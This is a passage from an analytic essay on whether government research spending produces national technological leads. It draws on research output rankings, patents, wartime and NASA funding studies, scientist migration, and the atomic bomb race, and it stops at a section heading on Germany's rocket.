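China leads in 69 of the 74 fields in the latest edition, up from 66 a year earlier, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), published on The Strategist, the institute's own commentary site. Between 2003 and 2007, the United States led in 60 of the 64 fields then on the list, according to Coughter's summary of the institute's work, and China led in three, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*.

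China's research spending rose enormously over the same years, so the broad trend fits the idea that countries publish more papers when they spend more. But the number of fields led exaggerates the change, because a country can go from leading no fields to leading all of them by moving from slightly behind to slightly ahead in each. China most recently took the lead in natural language processing, genetic engineering and nuclear medicine, and the United States had been narrowly ahead in all three.

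Spending predicts the details less well. Basic research produces a large share of papers, and the United States spends about twice as much on it as China, even at purchasing power parity. China's lead in papers may be partly due to lower salaries, understated Chinese figures for basic research spending, or the cash bonuses that many Chinese universities used to pay for publishing in leading journals. American firms also do a lot of research they never publish. Below the top two countries, the ranking matches budgets even less closely.

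| Country | Fields in which it ranks in the top five |
|---|---|
| India | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 40 |
| South Korea | 36 |
| Germany | 27 |
| Italy | 16 |
| Iran | 8 |
| Japan | 3 |
| France | 2 |

Japan has the third-largest research budget in the world but appears near the bottom of this list. Italy spends much less on research than France but appears in eight times as many fields. Iran ranks ahead of the United States in papers on smart materials and biofuels, but few people would conclude that it has better technology in those fields.

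The Strategist says the tracker measures research effort, not a country's present level of technology, but it presents the counts as a sign of where each country is heading. It rates 41 fields as at high risk of a Chinese monopoly, up from 33. A field gets that rating when the leading country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as the next and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. "Monopoly" seems the wrong word, because a lead in published papers, which anyone can read, does not shut rivals out the way control of a factory or a key component can.

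The old rankings offer a rough check on their value as forecasts. China led in only three fields in 2003–2007, yet it has since become the largest producer of batteries, solar cells, small drones and refined rare earths, all of which belong to fields on the list. Anyone who had used papers to pick the future industrial leader would have missed at least one of those. (In batteries and solar cells, Chinese firms are also at or near the frontier.)

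Rankings based on papers can also overstate a country's technological strength. *China Leads Research in 90% of Crucial Technologies* (You, 2026), a news story in *Nature*, covers the institute's previous update and its critics. China ranks first for papers on advanced aircraft engines and has a large state-owned aerospace industry, but one specialist in the story uses engines as an example of how highly cited papers need not lead to engineering skill or commercial success. When China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, its engines came from a joint venture between American and French firms. An engine maker needs alloys, casting methods and years of test data, little of which appears in journals. Natural language processing is similar. China has taken the lead in papers, but American companies still have the strongest language models.

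The narrower Nature Index counts papers in selected leading science and health journals and divides the credit among the authors' institutions. China overtook the United States in the index in 2024. This agrees with the Australian ranking but adds little independent support, because both count papers and miss work that companies don't publish.

### Chinese patent counts

Patents are closer to products than papers are, but the economist Zvi Griliches, whom Furman and Hayes quote, warned that "not all inventions are patentable, not all inventions are patented", and that the patented ones vary greatly in quality.

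China's patent office receives more than 1.5 million applications a year, far more than any other. For years local governments paid firms and universities to file, whatever the inventions were worth, until the national authorities ordered an end to the payments in 2021. Research spending grew quickly over the same period, so patent numbers rose along with spending, but the subsidies would have raised them even if the quality of research had stayed the same.

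Domestic patent counts overstate what China invents. International counts avoid much of this problem, since a firm that files abroad usually expects to earn back the cost. Chinese applicants file only a small fraction of their inventions abroad, while American applicants file a much larger share. But a Chinese firm that sells only at home has less reason to file abroad, so international counts probably understate what China invents.

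## What happened when governments suddenly spent more on research

Governments raise research budgets partly because they fear falling behind, so a fair test of what the spending achieves needs changes in spending that happened for other reasons. Wars and political shocks come close to meeting this condition. The Second World War, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 all led the American government to quickly spend much more on research, and some places and industries received far more of the money than others. Economists have used these and similar events to estimate what the extra spending achieved.

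### Wartime contracts and the places that won them

Before 1940 the American government paid for very little research outside agriculture. That June, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee for weapons research, which grew a year later into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). By 1945, OSRD had signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion at recent prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent years.

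Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected the contracts from archives and tracked American patents from 1930 to 1970. They grouped the patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD research, then compared clusters with high and low shares before and after the war.

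The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded research during World War II. In the 1930s, patenting had grown in parallel in the clusters that later received the most OSRD research and those that received none, which suggests that OSRD did not simply choose places that were already pulling ahead. By 1970, the first group produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than the second. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, so the gap was still growing 25 years after the funding ended.

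Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, had the main laboratories for radar research. Its communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war and then fell back to about their prewar level. By 1965 they had risen to more than ten times that level.

Gross and Sampat found that patents citing OSRD inventions explain almost none of this late growth, and OSRD's own contractors explain little of it. Clusters that received much government research money after the war grew about as fast as those that didn't. Firms already working in a cluster patented more, and so did new firms and firms that moved in from other places or fields. Gross and Sampat think the clusters kept growing because firms benefit from nearby skilled workers and suppliers and from one another's ideas.

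All of the growth was in counties that had already been in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s. This fits the formula A = E × R^β, in which money multiplies a place's existing capacity. Clusters with little OSRD research lost ground after the war, so some invention may have moved from one part of the United States to another. The country as a whole therefore gained less than the 40% to 50% difference between clusters suggests.

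Gross and Sampat also compared American patents with British and French ones. In the quarter of fields where OSRD had been most active, American patenting rose over 40% more than patenting in the other two countries. This is the closest any research in this section comes to measuring a national lead. But their method removes differences between countries that affected all fields equally, which usefully excludes the general damage the war did to Britain and France but also excludes any general American advantage. The result shows that American invention shifted towards electronics and communications, but not how far ahead the United States was in those fields. The comparison also leaves out the Soviet Union, its main rival after the war.

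The weapons arrived much faster than the clusters. In a 1946 history of its radar laboratory, MIT claimed that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. The university was judging its own work, but the Allies did use radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb before the war ended.

In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that parts of OSRD's approach remain useful, especially in a crisis, but they rightly warn against applying the wartime example too widely. OSRD started from almost nothing, so its budget was an enormous proportional increase. A government that already pays for a fifth of national research would need vastly more money to match that increase. The military also told OSRD what it needed. By the autumn of 1941, 78% of the top American physicists had worked on OSRD projects, a level of participation few governments could arrange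 in peacetime.

### NASA contracts and Soviet technology

After Sputnik, the United States created the civilian space agency NASA in 1958 and set out to reach the Moon. NASA gave contracts to the firms it thought most capable. Those firms might have grown quickly anyway, so simply comparing them with other firms could overstate the effect of NASA's spending.

Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, dealt with this problem by using declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. Soviet engineers chose technologies to suit their own space programme, regardless of what American firms were good at. Kantor and Whalley compared the scientific terms in the CIA reports with those in American patents from before 1958. They scored each industry in each county by how similar its patents were to the Soviet technology. A high score meant that local inventors had been working on what a space programme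 would need before the United States had one.

Their data cover manufacturing in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. They tested whether the high-scoring counties grew faster than the low-scoring ones after 1958, and whether the difference was larger in transport equipment and electronics, the two industries that received nearly 90% of NASA's manufacturing contract money. Before 1958, the two groups grew at almost the same rate.

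NASA spent more in the high-scoring places, and their space industries gained output, jobs and equipment. Each dollar of contracts added about $1.60 to local output, both during the Moon race and afterwards, which is close to the $1.80 economists typically find for other local government spending. Inventors moved towards the places with contracts, but Kantor and Whalley estimate that gains and losses elsewhere roughly cancelled out, so the national effect was about the same as the local one.

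Kantor and Whalley found no measurable effect on productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and equipment. The space industries produced more mainly by hiring more people and buying more machines. The researchers also estimate an annual return of 77% on the contracts, but this figure counts extra output, which includes the wages of the extra workers, so it does not show that NASA's research made firms more productive.

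The comparison would miss any knowledge that spread evenly across the country, and it leaves out NASA's spending at universities and in its own laboratories, so Kantor and Whalley regard their estimates as a lower bound. The United States still reached the Moon first, so a country can take the lead in a very demanding technology without any visible improvement in the productivity of the firms that built it.

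### Public money and private research

Government research could displace private research, for example by hiring engineers whom firms would otherwise have employed. It could also attract private research by paying for laboratories and training that firms later use for commercial projects. If each public dollar displaced a private one, a larger government budget would not increase a country's total research spending.

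Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* with data on 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009, and on about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favour struggling industries or thriving ones, and either would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend mostly on wars, elections and foreign threats. They estimated each industry's share of a country's defence research budget from the pattern in the United States and France, which let them isolate changes in public funding that had little to do with an industry's prospects.

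A 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry led firms there to increase their own research by about 5% the following year. For individual French firms, the increase was 1.2%. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) put the average at 5% to 6%. Military wages and purchases other than research had no clear effect on private research, which suggests that firms weren't simply responding to the prospect of future defence sales.

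The value of the effect in dollars depends on how much the government already pays for. With the authors' preferred estimate,

extra private dollars per public dollar = 0.518 × (private research ÷ public research).

At the average values in the data, firms spend nearly twelve times as much on research as the government, so an extra public dollar brings about $6 of private spending. In American aerospace in 2002, firms spent $5.3 billion of their own money and the government paid for $4.3 billion, so an extra public dollar brought only about 64 cents. The aerospace figure is probably the better guide to strategic technologies, because governments pay for a large share of the research in many of them.

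American spending on defence research rose from 0.45% of national output in 2001 to 0.60% in 2004. Moretti and his co-authors estimate that this had a small effect on productivity, raising its annual growth by 0.005 percentage points when the average growth rate was about 0.4%. They measured only short-term effects within each industry, so the full effect may be larger.

### Spillovers across borders

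Moretti and colleagues used the same data to study how government research spending affects firms in other countries. For each industry in each country, they calculated how much research other governments were funding in that industry. They gave more weight to similar or nearby countries, and tried several measures of similarity. When foreign governments spent more, domestic firms usually did more research. The effect was strongest between countries that patent in similar technologies.

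Foreign firms may spend more because they learn from the published results of government research and find new projects worth pursuing. They may also be afraid of falling behind, as in the race models. Only the learning is a spillover in the sense of a free benefit, but both reactions would reduce the advantage a government gains by spending more.

Research that foreign firms paid for had no such effect, and in some comparisons it discouraged domestic research. An increase in American public research therefore has two opposing effects on firms in other countries. It encourages their research directly, but it also leads American firms to do more research, which can discourage theirs. The paper estimates that the increase after 2001 led other OECD countries to do very slightly less research overall but still made them a little more productive.

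The results for productivity are harder to interpret. When the analysis included research by neighbouring countries, a country's own research no longer had a clear separate effect on its productivity, partly because research at home and abroad rises and falls together, which makes the two effects difficult to tell apart. The evidence on foreign spending is also weaker, because the study did not isolate changes in foreign budgets the way it did for domestic ones.

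These countries were all OECD members, and most were allies that traded freely and published openly. The data do not include the Soviet Union or China. Secrecy and export controls might prevent a rival from benefiting as much as an ally would, though a rival that sends many students abroad or spies effectively might benefit just as much.

### How long the returns take

The study covering the longest period is *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025). It examines American research funding since 1947 at the five agencies that account for about 90% of the federal total: the defence and energy departments, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Fieldhouse and Mertens read the budgets, speeches and committee reports behind 257 large changes in funding. They excluded 46 that were responses to the state of the economy,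 such as the stimulus of 2009, and tracked what happened in the 15 years after the others.

An increase in non-defence funding worked its way through the economy slowly.

| Measure | Timing after Congress raised funding |
|---|---|
| Government research spending | Little change for 18 months, peak after about 6 years |
| Number of researchers | Higher after 3 to 8 years |
| Valuable patents | Higher after 7 to 13 years |
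| New doctorates in science and engineering | Higher from year 7 or 8, peak around year 10 |
| Business productivity | Higher after 8 to 15 years |

Fieldhouse and Mertens measure a patent's value by how the stock market reacted to it. Some of the delay occurs before research begins, because agencies take years to spend the money Congress approves. Kantor and Whalley found a similar delay in the space programme. In the places best suited to space work, the rise in NASA patents was nearly twice as large after 1972 as during the Moon race.

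Government research capital is the stock of past research, minus what has become obsolete. Raising it by 1% through non-defence research eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%. Some of that gain came from extra schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments built in the same years, and Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute about 0.11% to the research itself. Government research capital is worth about 6% of annual national output, so an extra dollar of it raises output by 0.11 ÷ 0.06, or about $1.80 a year.

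The estimated return on non-defence government research is between 140% and 210% a year, depending on the calculation. About 16 percentage points of this goes on replacing knowledge that becomes obsolete. Even after subtracting this, the return is many times the 12.4% that the Congressional Budget Office estimates for roads and other public infrastructure. By these estimates, non-defence government research accounts for about a fifth of American productivity growth since the Second World War.

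Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate depends heavily on the early Cold War. When they left out NASA, the return stayed about the same but became much less certain. When they left out the late 1950s and early 1960s, the evidence for any effect became marginal. They also found that NASA funding alone raised national productivity, whereas Kantor and Whalley found no gain among NASA's contractors. Both could be right, because a comparison between counties cannot detect a benefit that reaches every county. But national figures also reflect anything else that changed in the same period, and American productivity grew quickly in the 1960s for many reasons. The evidence that non-defence research pays off seems strong, but the evidence for a return as high as 200% is weaker.

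Estimates of how defence research affects productivity are inconclusive, ranging from negative to positive with wide margins of error. Secrecy may prevent the knowledge from spreading, or the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. Defence and non-defence money also fund different work. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, while up to 32 cents of each extra non-defence dollar went to basic research, which others can use more widely.

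Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that private research rose for about five years after an increase in defence research and then fell below where it would otherwise have been. The increase in private research that Moretti and his co-authors found the year after defence research rose may therefore be temporary.

These figures measure the productivity of civilian businesses, so they do not show that defence research fails at its purpose. A quieter submarine would not raise that productivity even if it gave the navy a ten-year lead.

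### From growth at home to a lead abroad

These studies support the claim that extra research spending usually causes a country to produce more knowledge and output than it otherwise would. They use different events, data and methods, and all find some gain at home, though the gain from the Moon programme looks much like that from any other government spending.

Patents, private research budgets and productivity don't measure whether the spending country moved further ahead of a rival. All three can rise while the lag between two countries stays the same, if the rival's research is also growing. They can also stay flat while one country takes a clear lead in a particular weapon or machine.

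The delays make annual budgets especially unreliable forecasts. If American delays also apply to China, the effects of its 2024 spending would appear in its productivity between about 2032 and 2039. Company research, which makes up most of both countries' totals, probably yields results sooner than government research, and a crash programme with a clear goal can produce a working device within a few years, as OSRD did with radar. But each country's general technological strength today depends much more on what it spent in the 2010s than on which country spent more last year.

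These events are also harder to use for studying leadership. Fieldhouse and Mertens include increases in defence research that followed fears of a missile gap with the Soviet Union. This is reasonable for their purpose, because Soviet missiles had little direct effect on the productivity of American businesses. But using the same increases to test whether money produces a lead in missiles would run into the problem that the race models start from, because the United States spent the money in response to the feared gap.

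## What happened when scientists moved

In the studies of wars and space programmes, funding changed first and researchers followed it. In other episodes, governments expelled scientists, let them emigrate or cut them off from colleagues abroad, for reasons that had little to do with research budgets.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

On April 7, 1933, about two months after the Nazis took power, a new German law forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent" out of their jobs. Professors were civil servants, so universities had to dismiss their Jewish staff. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, about one in six. During the war, Allied bombs also destroyed laboratories and lecture halls at some of these universities.

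*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists with the effects of bombing. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and the bomb damage was just as uneven. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing targeted departments that were already declining, so the departments that escaped show roughly what would have happened to the others without these losses.

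A department that lost 10% of its scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss did not last. (A standard deviation measures how far a typical department is from the average. If output follows a bell curve, the first loss moves a middling department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second moves it to the 48th.)

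The long decline came mainly from hiring, because departments that had lost good scientists attracted weaker ones afterwards. Losing a star did the most harm. Colleagues who stayed published about as much as before, but doctoral students who lost eminent supervisors did worse.

Waldinger compares equal percentages of staff and buildings, which may not cost the same. If a tenth of the staff cost four times as much as a tenth of the buildings, a ministry would get the same short-run result from spending the same amount on either. The difference in how long the losses lasted matters more. Universities could rebuild with money, but they could not bring back people who had fled or died. Science in the 1930s also needed less equipment than it does now, so the gap between the two effects may be smaller for a technology that depends on very expensive machines.

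### The chemists who reached America

Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 later worked in the United States and another 26 in Britain. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) estimated how the chemists who went to the United States affected invention there. They chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent. Émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb may have mattered more to American power, but their work was secret and seldom led to patents.

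Moser and colleagues found 166 technology classes in the American patent system in which at least one German or Austrian academic chemist held a patent between 1920 and 1970. In 60 of them, at least one of these chemists had emigrated to the United States. The other 106 are a better comparison than the rest of American industry, because German chemists led the world in the early twentieth century and the fields they worked in might have grown quickly anyway. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the 60 classes relative to the other 106.

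To check whether the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to boom in America, the researchers looked at the 49 classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever those chemists later went. Nobody had picked those fields with American prospects after 1933 in mind. An estimate based on these classes shows an increase of 71%, which suggests that the émigrés ended up in less promising fields, if anything. This fits the history, since Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent refugees and antisemitism kept others out of good American jobs. The chemical firm Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. However, the estimate shrinks most when the researchers allow each class to follow its own earlier trend, so part of the growth may have begun before the émigrés arrived.

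The growth came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. The émigrés' own patents, about ten a year at their peak, were far too few to explain it, and Americans already working in those fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' American co-inventors became much more active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s, and so did people who worked with those co-inventors. The 26 professors also represent a larger group, including younger German chemists who were not yet professors but patented in the same fields, so the whole 31% should not be credited to the professors alone.

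When a researcher moves between two rival countries, one gains what the other loses. Suppose each has 100 equally good researchers. If one trains ten more, it has 10% more than its rival, but if it attracts ten from the rival instead, it has 110 to the rival's 90, or 22% more. Germany lost many of its best scientists in this way without any American effort to outspend it. The United States made entry difficult by imposing strict visa rules and demanding financial guarantees.

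### Cut off from the frontier

Scientists can also lose touch with each other without moving. The First World War divided most of the scientific world into the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used library stamps at Harvard to track how late foreign journals arrived. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the First World War and about 500 days in 1917. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 and seven between 1915 and 1918.

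The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Scientists kept citing enemy research from before the war about as much as they had previously, so they probably had not seen the newer papers, rather than leaving them out from patriotism.

Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with scientists in the same country who had relied on research at home. American biochemists, unlike American biologists, had depended on work from the other camp. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp's best work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The results hold when chemists, many of whom worked on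 poison gas, are excluded, and the researchers found no sign that the affected scientists had died in greater numbers.

Losing access to the most-cited 1% of research did at least twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%, and the most productive scientists were harmed most. Both findings matter at the frontier of a technology, where a few people build on a small amount of very recent work.

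Isolation hurts the side that depends more on the other, and it can hurt both. Closed borders lengthen the bigger spender's lead in the race models, but they also slow progress at the frontier, because the leader loses access to the rival's discoveries.

Modern breaks have been less complete. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, estimate that Ukrainian scientists' paper output fell by about 10% after the Russian invasion, and that their collaborations with Russians fell by more than 40%. The war also damaged buildings at 22% of Ukraine's top universities, so the drop in papers has several causes. A commentary on Social Science Space (2022) described collaboration breaking down in microelectronics and quantum computing because of security concerns "on both sides". Its author accepted that democracies need to respond to China's growing strength but warned that cutting ties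 slows research. The First World War results suggest that the strongest researchers in fields that rely on the other country's latest work would lose most. Some Americans are now in that position, since China publishes more highly cited papers than any other country in most of the fields that the Australian tracker covers.

### Soviet mathematicians and a fixed number of jobs

The Soviet Union had isolated its mathematicians. They needed special permission to publish abroad, and officials opened their letters. After 1991, about 1,050 of the mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of those settled in the United States.

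The newcomers published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, against 7 for the mathematicians already in America. They also brought knowledge that was hard to get any other way. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. A visiting Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, knew of a body of Soviet work on such problems. Translations of many Soviet journals had been available for decades, but Americans had often not read them. After 1990, the share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

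Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians affected American mathematicians. Decades of separation had left the two countries with different specialities. For every American paper, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 on integral equations but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose work overlapped with Soviet mathematics to those whose work did not.

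Americans in the overlapping fields published less after 1992 and wrote fewer outstanding papers. More of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. Compared with no correlation with the Soviet mix of fields, a perfect correlation reduced output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 over 17 years, about a third of what the average American published in that time. Few Americans had a perfect correlation. The highest among the ten most prolific was 0.63, so the typical loss was well below a third.

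The émigrés' papers roughly made up for those Americans no longer wrote. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. They think it was limited mainly by the number of university posts, and also by journal space and readers' limited attention. In 1991, unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12%.

This result fits fairly well with the one for chemists, although the two seem to conflict. In both cases, people already in the field became no more productive. Newcomers could enter chemistry because firms were willing to hire them and a patent does not take up another inventor's place, whereas a new mathematician often needed a post that someone else would have held. An inflow of scientists adds to a country's research when there is money to employ them.

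Counting papers may also miss some of the gain. If the émigrés wrote better papers than the mathematicians they displaced, or passed on methods that changed other people's work, American mathematics could have advanced even if the number of papers didn't rise. At the frontier, these gains in quality could matter more than quantity.

### Bringing scientists back to China

China has deliberately tried to attract talent through its Young Thousand Talents programme, which offers scientists working overseas income subsidies and start-up grants if they move to China. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang followed 339 people from the programme's first four cohorts and published the results in *Science* in 2023.

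The recruits were good but not usually the very best. They ranked in the top 10% to 15% for productivity among early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. After the move, the returnees published 27% more papers than peers who stayed abroad. They published 144% more papers as last author, the place that usually goes to the head of the laboratory, according to SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary from a Stanford research centre on China. The gains were considerably smaller after adjusting for the returnees' larger grants and teams.

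Much of the gain in this case came from funding. Scientists who would have been junior members of American laboratories got their own laboratories and staff, and published more. The gain was still real, since funding was the point of the offer. But China bought the extra papers with resources that might have raised the output of scientists who had never left.

By contrast, *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary draft on the same programme, found no net effect on recruits' output over six years. It matched recruits with similar scientists and found that the recruits' output dropped at first and then recovered. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing how much the choice of comparison group matters. Even if the programme made nobody more productive, it moved research from one country to the other, which could matter more than the recruits' publication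 rates when comparing China and the United States.

### Why money runs into a shortage of people

A government that raises its research budget has to spend most of the increase on salaries, because they make up most research spending. But training a physicist takes years, and few people in other professions can become engineers when pay rises. In the short run, employers mostly compete for the same scientists, so part of the new money raises their pay for work they would have done anyway.

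Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this pattern in American wage data. Federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the research, adds mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that appeared to produce $100 million of extra research would have produced between $67 million and $77 million.

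A shortage of researchers weakens the link between money and results because part of any budget increase goes to higher pay. Suppose a 1% rise in pay brings in h% more researchers. The budget is pay multiplied by the number of researchers, so the number of researchers grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power h/(1 + h). If h is 0.5, doubling the budget raises pay by 59% and the number of researchers by only 26%. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, it grows with the budget raised to a power of about 0.17. Sequeira and Neves found that estimates of the returns to research are higher when economists count researchers instead of money, and this effect of pay may be part of the reason.

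The effect also appears outside defence work and outside the United States. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2013) studied a Dutch scheme that subsidised firms' research wages between 1997 and 2004. When the subsidised fraction of the wage rose by 10%, research pay rose by 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. Most of the subsidy did not go into higher pay, but the effect on pay did not fade with time.

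Higher pay also raises costs for firms that get no public money, and Goolsbee argues that this crowds out private invention. Results from Moretti and co-authors suggest that, on average, public research encourages private invention more than these higher costs discourage it. This could be different in a field with very few specialists.

Shortages of scientists ease eventually, but the extra doctorates that Fieldhouse and Mertens observed took years to appear. A government that needs scientists sooner can recruit them from abroad, as China has done, or direct scientists to the work, as the United States did through OSRD.

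### From whole fields to one technology

In these episodes, the movement of scientists did more than money to change where the best research happened. German science lost ground because of a racial law, and American chemistry gained from refugees whom the government had done little to attract. Money mattered most as a way to employ scientists, which is why 336 outstanding mathematicians added so little to American output and why Chinese returnees with large grants did better. A rival may lack scientists to fill its laboratories or laboratories to employ its scientists, and its budget alone does not show which.

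The implications for a single technology are less clear. The chemistry result is an average over 60 patent classes, and the gain in any one of them could have been zero or very large. The 31% rise could also consist of many small inventions that did not advance the frontier.

Some evidence, however, suggests larger effects in a narrow technology. The most productive scientists lost most from isolation, and departments suffered most when they lost stars. If only a few dozen people know how to do the hardest step, as can happen with a new weapon or an advanced manufacturing process, the departure of five may set a country back by years, and an average for a whole field would not show it. For AI too, where the leading researchers choose to work may be a better guide to the near future than a national research total. But a technology that also needs a scarce machine may not move with its experts,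 since they cannot take the machine with them.

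## Rivalries in nuclear weapons, missiles and space

The evidence on wars and migration describes averages across firms, places and fields. In a few contests from the 1940s to the 1960s, two sides worked towards the same device and one got there first. Their budgets are hard to compare. American totals come from published accounts. German sums are in wartime marks, and their value in dollars depends on the exchange rate used. The Soviet Union kept its military budgets secret and set its own prices, so even full Soviet accounts would not show what a project cost in dollars. The German and Soviet figures below are therefore rough.

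| Programme | Money | People | Organisation | Full effort began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | About $2 billion | About 130,000 at the peak | One project under the army | 1942 | Test in July 1945 |
| German atomic research | Perhaps 8 million marks ($2–3 million) | Probably under 100 scientists | Several competing groups | Never | No bomb |
| Soviet atomic bomb | No reliable figure | Hundreds of thousands, many of them prisoners | One committee under Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's security chief | August 1945 | Test in August 1949 |
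| German V-2 rocket | About 2 billion marks ($500–800 million) | Tens of thousands, many of them prisoners | Army rocket centre | Late 1930s | In use from September 1944 |
| American Moon landing | $25.8 billion | About 400,000 at the peak | NASA directing private firms | 1961 | Landing in July 1969 |
| Soviet Moon landing | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Rival design bureaus | 1964 | Abandoned in 1974 |

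### The atomic bomb

Germany started nuclear research early. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and a year later the German army was funding research on it. In early 1942 the army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed most of the work to civilian physicists. That summer the American army took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb.

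The United States went on to spend perhaps 600 to 1,000 times as much as Germany. The simple race model, with p at 0.2, gives a side with a thousandth of its rival's budget a 20% chance of coming first, but Germany had almost no chance. Most of the American money paid for enormous plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium, and a bomb required one of those two materials. A country that spent less than the price of such a plant could gain knowledge but could not build a weapon.

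Germany chose to spend little on nuclear research, since it spent hundreds of times as much on rockets. The American budget was also a choice, and refugee scientists influenced it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The true figure is tens of kilograms, which is still small enough to be practical. Their work convinced the British government that a bomb was feasible, and the British findings then helped convince Washington. Other refugees, such as Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi, solved central technical problems. The United States could probably have built a bomb without them, though perhaps not by 1945.

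The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States (Shamberg, 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). That summer, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953.

Soviet spying began years before the Soviet Union made the bomb a priority, so the two can be judged separately. A Soviet agent in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who went to Los Alamos in 1944, later passed on the key information about implosion, which sets off a bomb by crushing its core with ordinary explosives. Yet the Soviet project stayed small throughout the war. Stalin launched a crash programme only after Hiroshima had shown that a bomb could be built, according to a summary of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in the library catalogue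 of UAM, a Mexican university.

A government that sees an even chance that a weapon is impossible must expect half of such projects to fail, however well it runs them. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 removed that risk for the Soviet Union by showing its leaders that an atomic bomb was possible, so they knew their spending would eventually produce one.

The Soviets still had to mine the uranium and build the plants. According to Kirkus Reviews, Holloway calls the result a "remarkable feat" for a country devastated by the war and credits a system that could concentrate resources on one project. The project used hundreds of thousands of prisoners in uranium mines and elsewhere, and its safety record was appalling.

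Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The British programme suggests that technical knowledge mattered less than the priority a government gave to building a bomb. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew much of what Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union, but Britain decided to build its own bomb only in January 1947 and gave the project far fewer resources than the Soviet Union did. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, almost six years after that decision, while the Soviet Union had taken four years.

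Copying the atomic bomb saved the Soviet Union less time than Mansfield's figures for commercial products would suggest. His imitators took 70% as long as the innovators, whereas the Soviet crash programme took four years and the American one about three, although the Soviet Union had a ruined economy and was short of uranium. The Soviet hydrogen bomb owed much less to spies, and Holloway regards it as largely a Soviet achievement. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design three years later, in November 1955.

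### Germany's rocket

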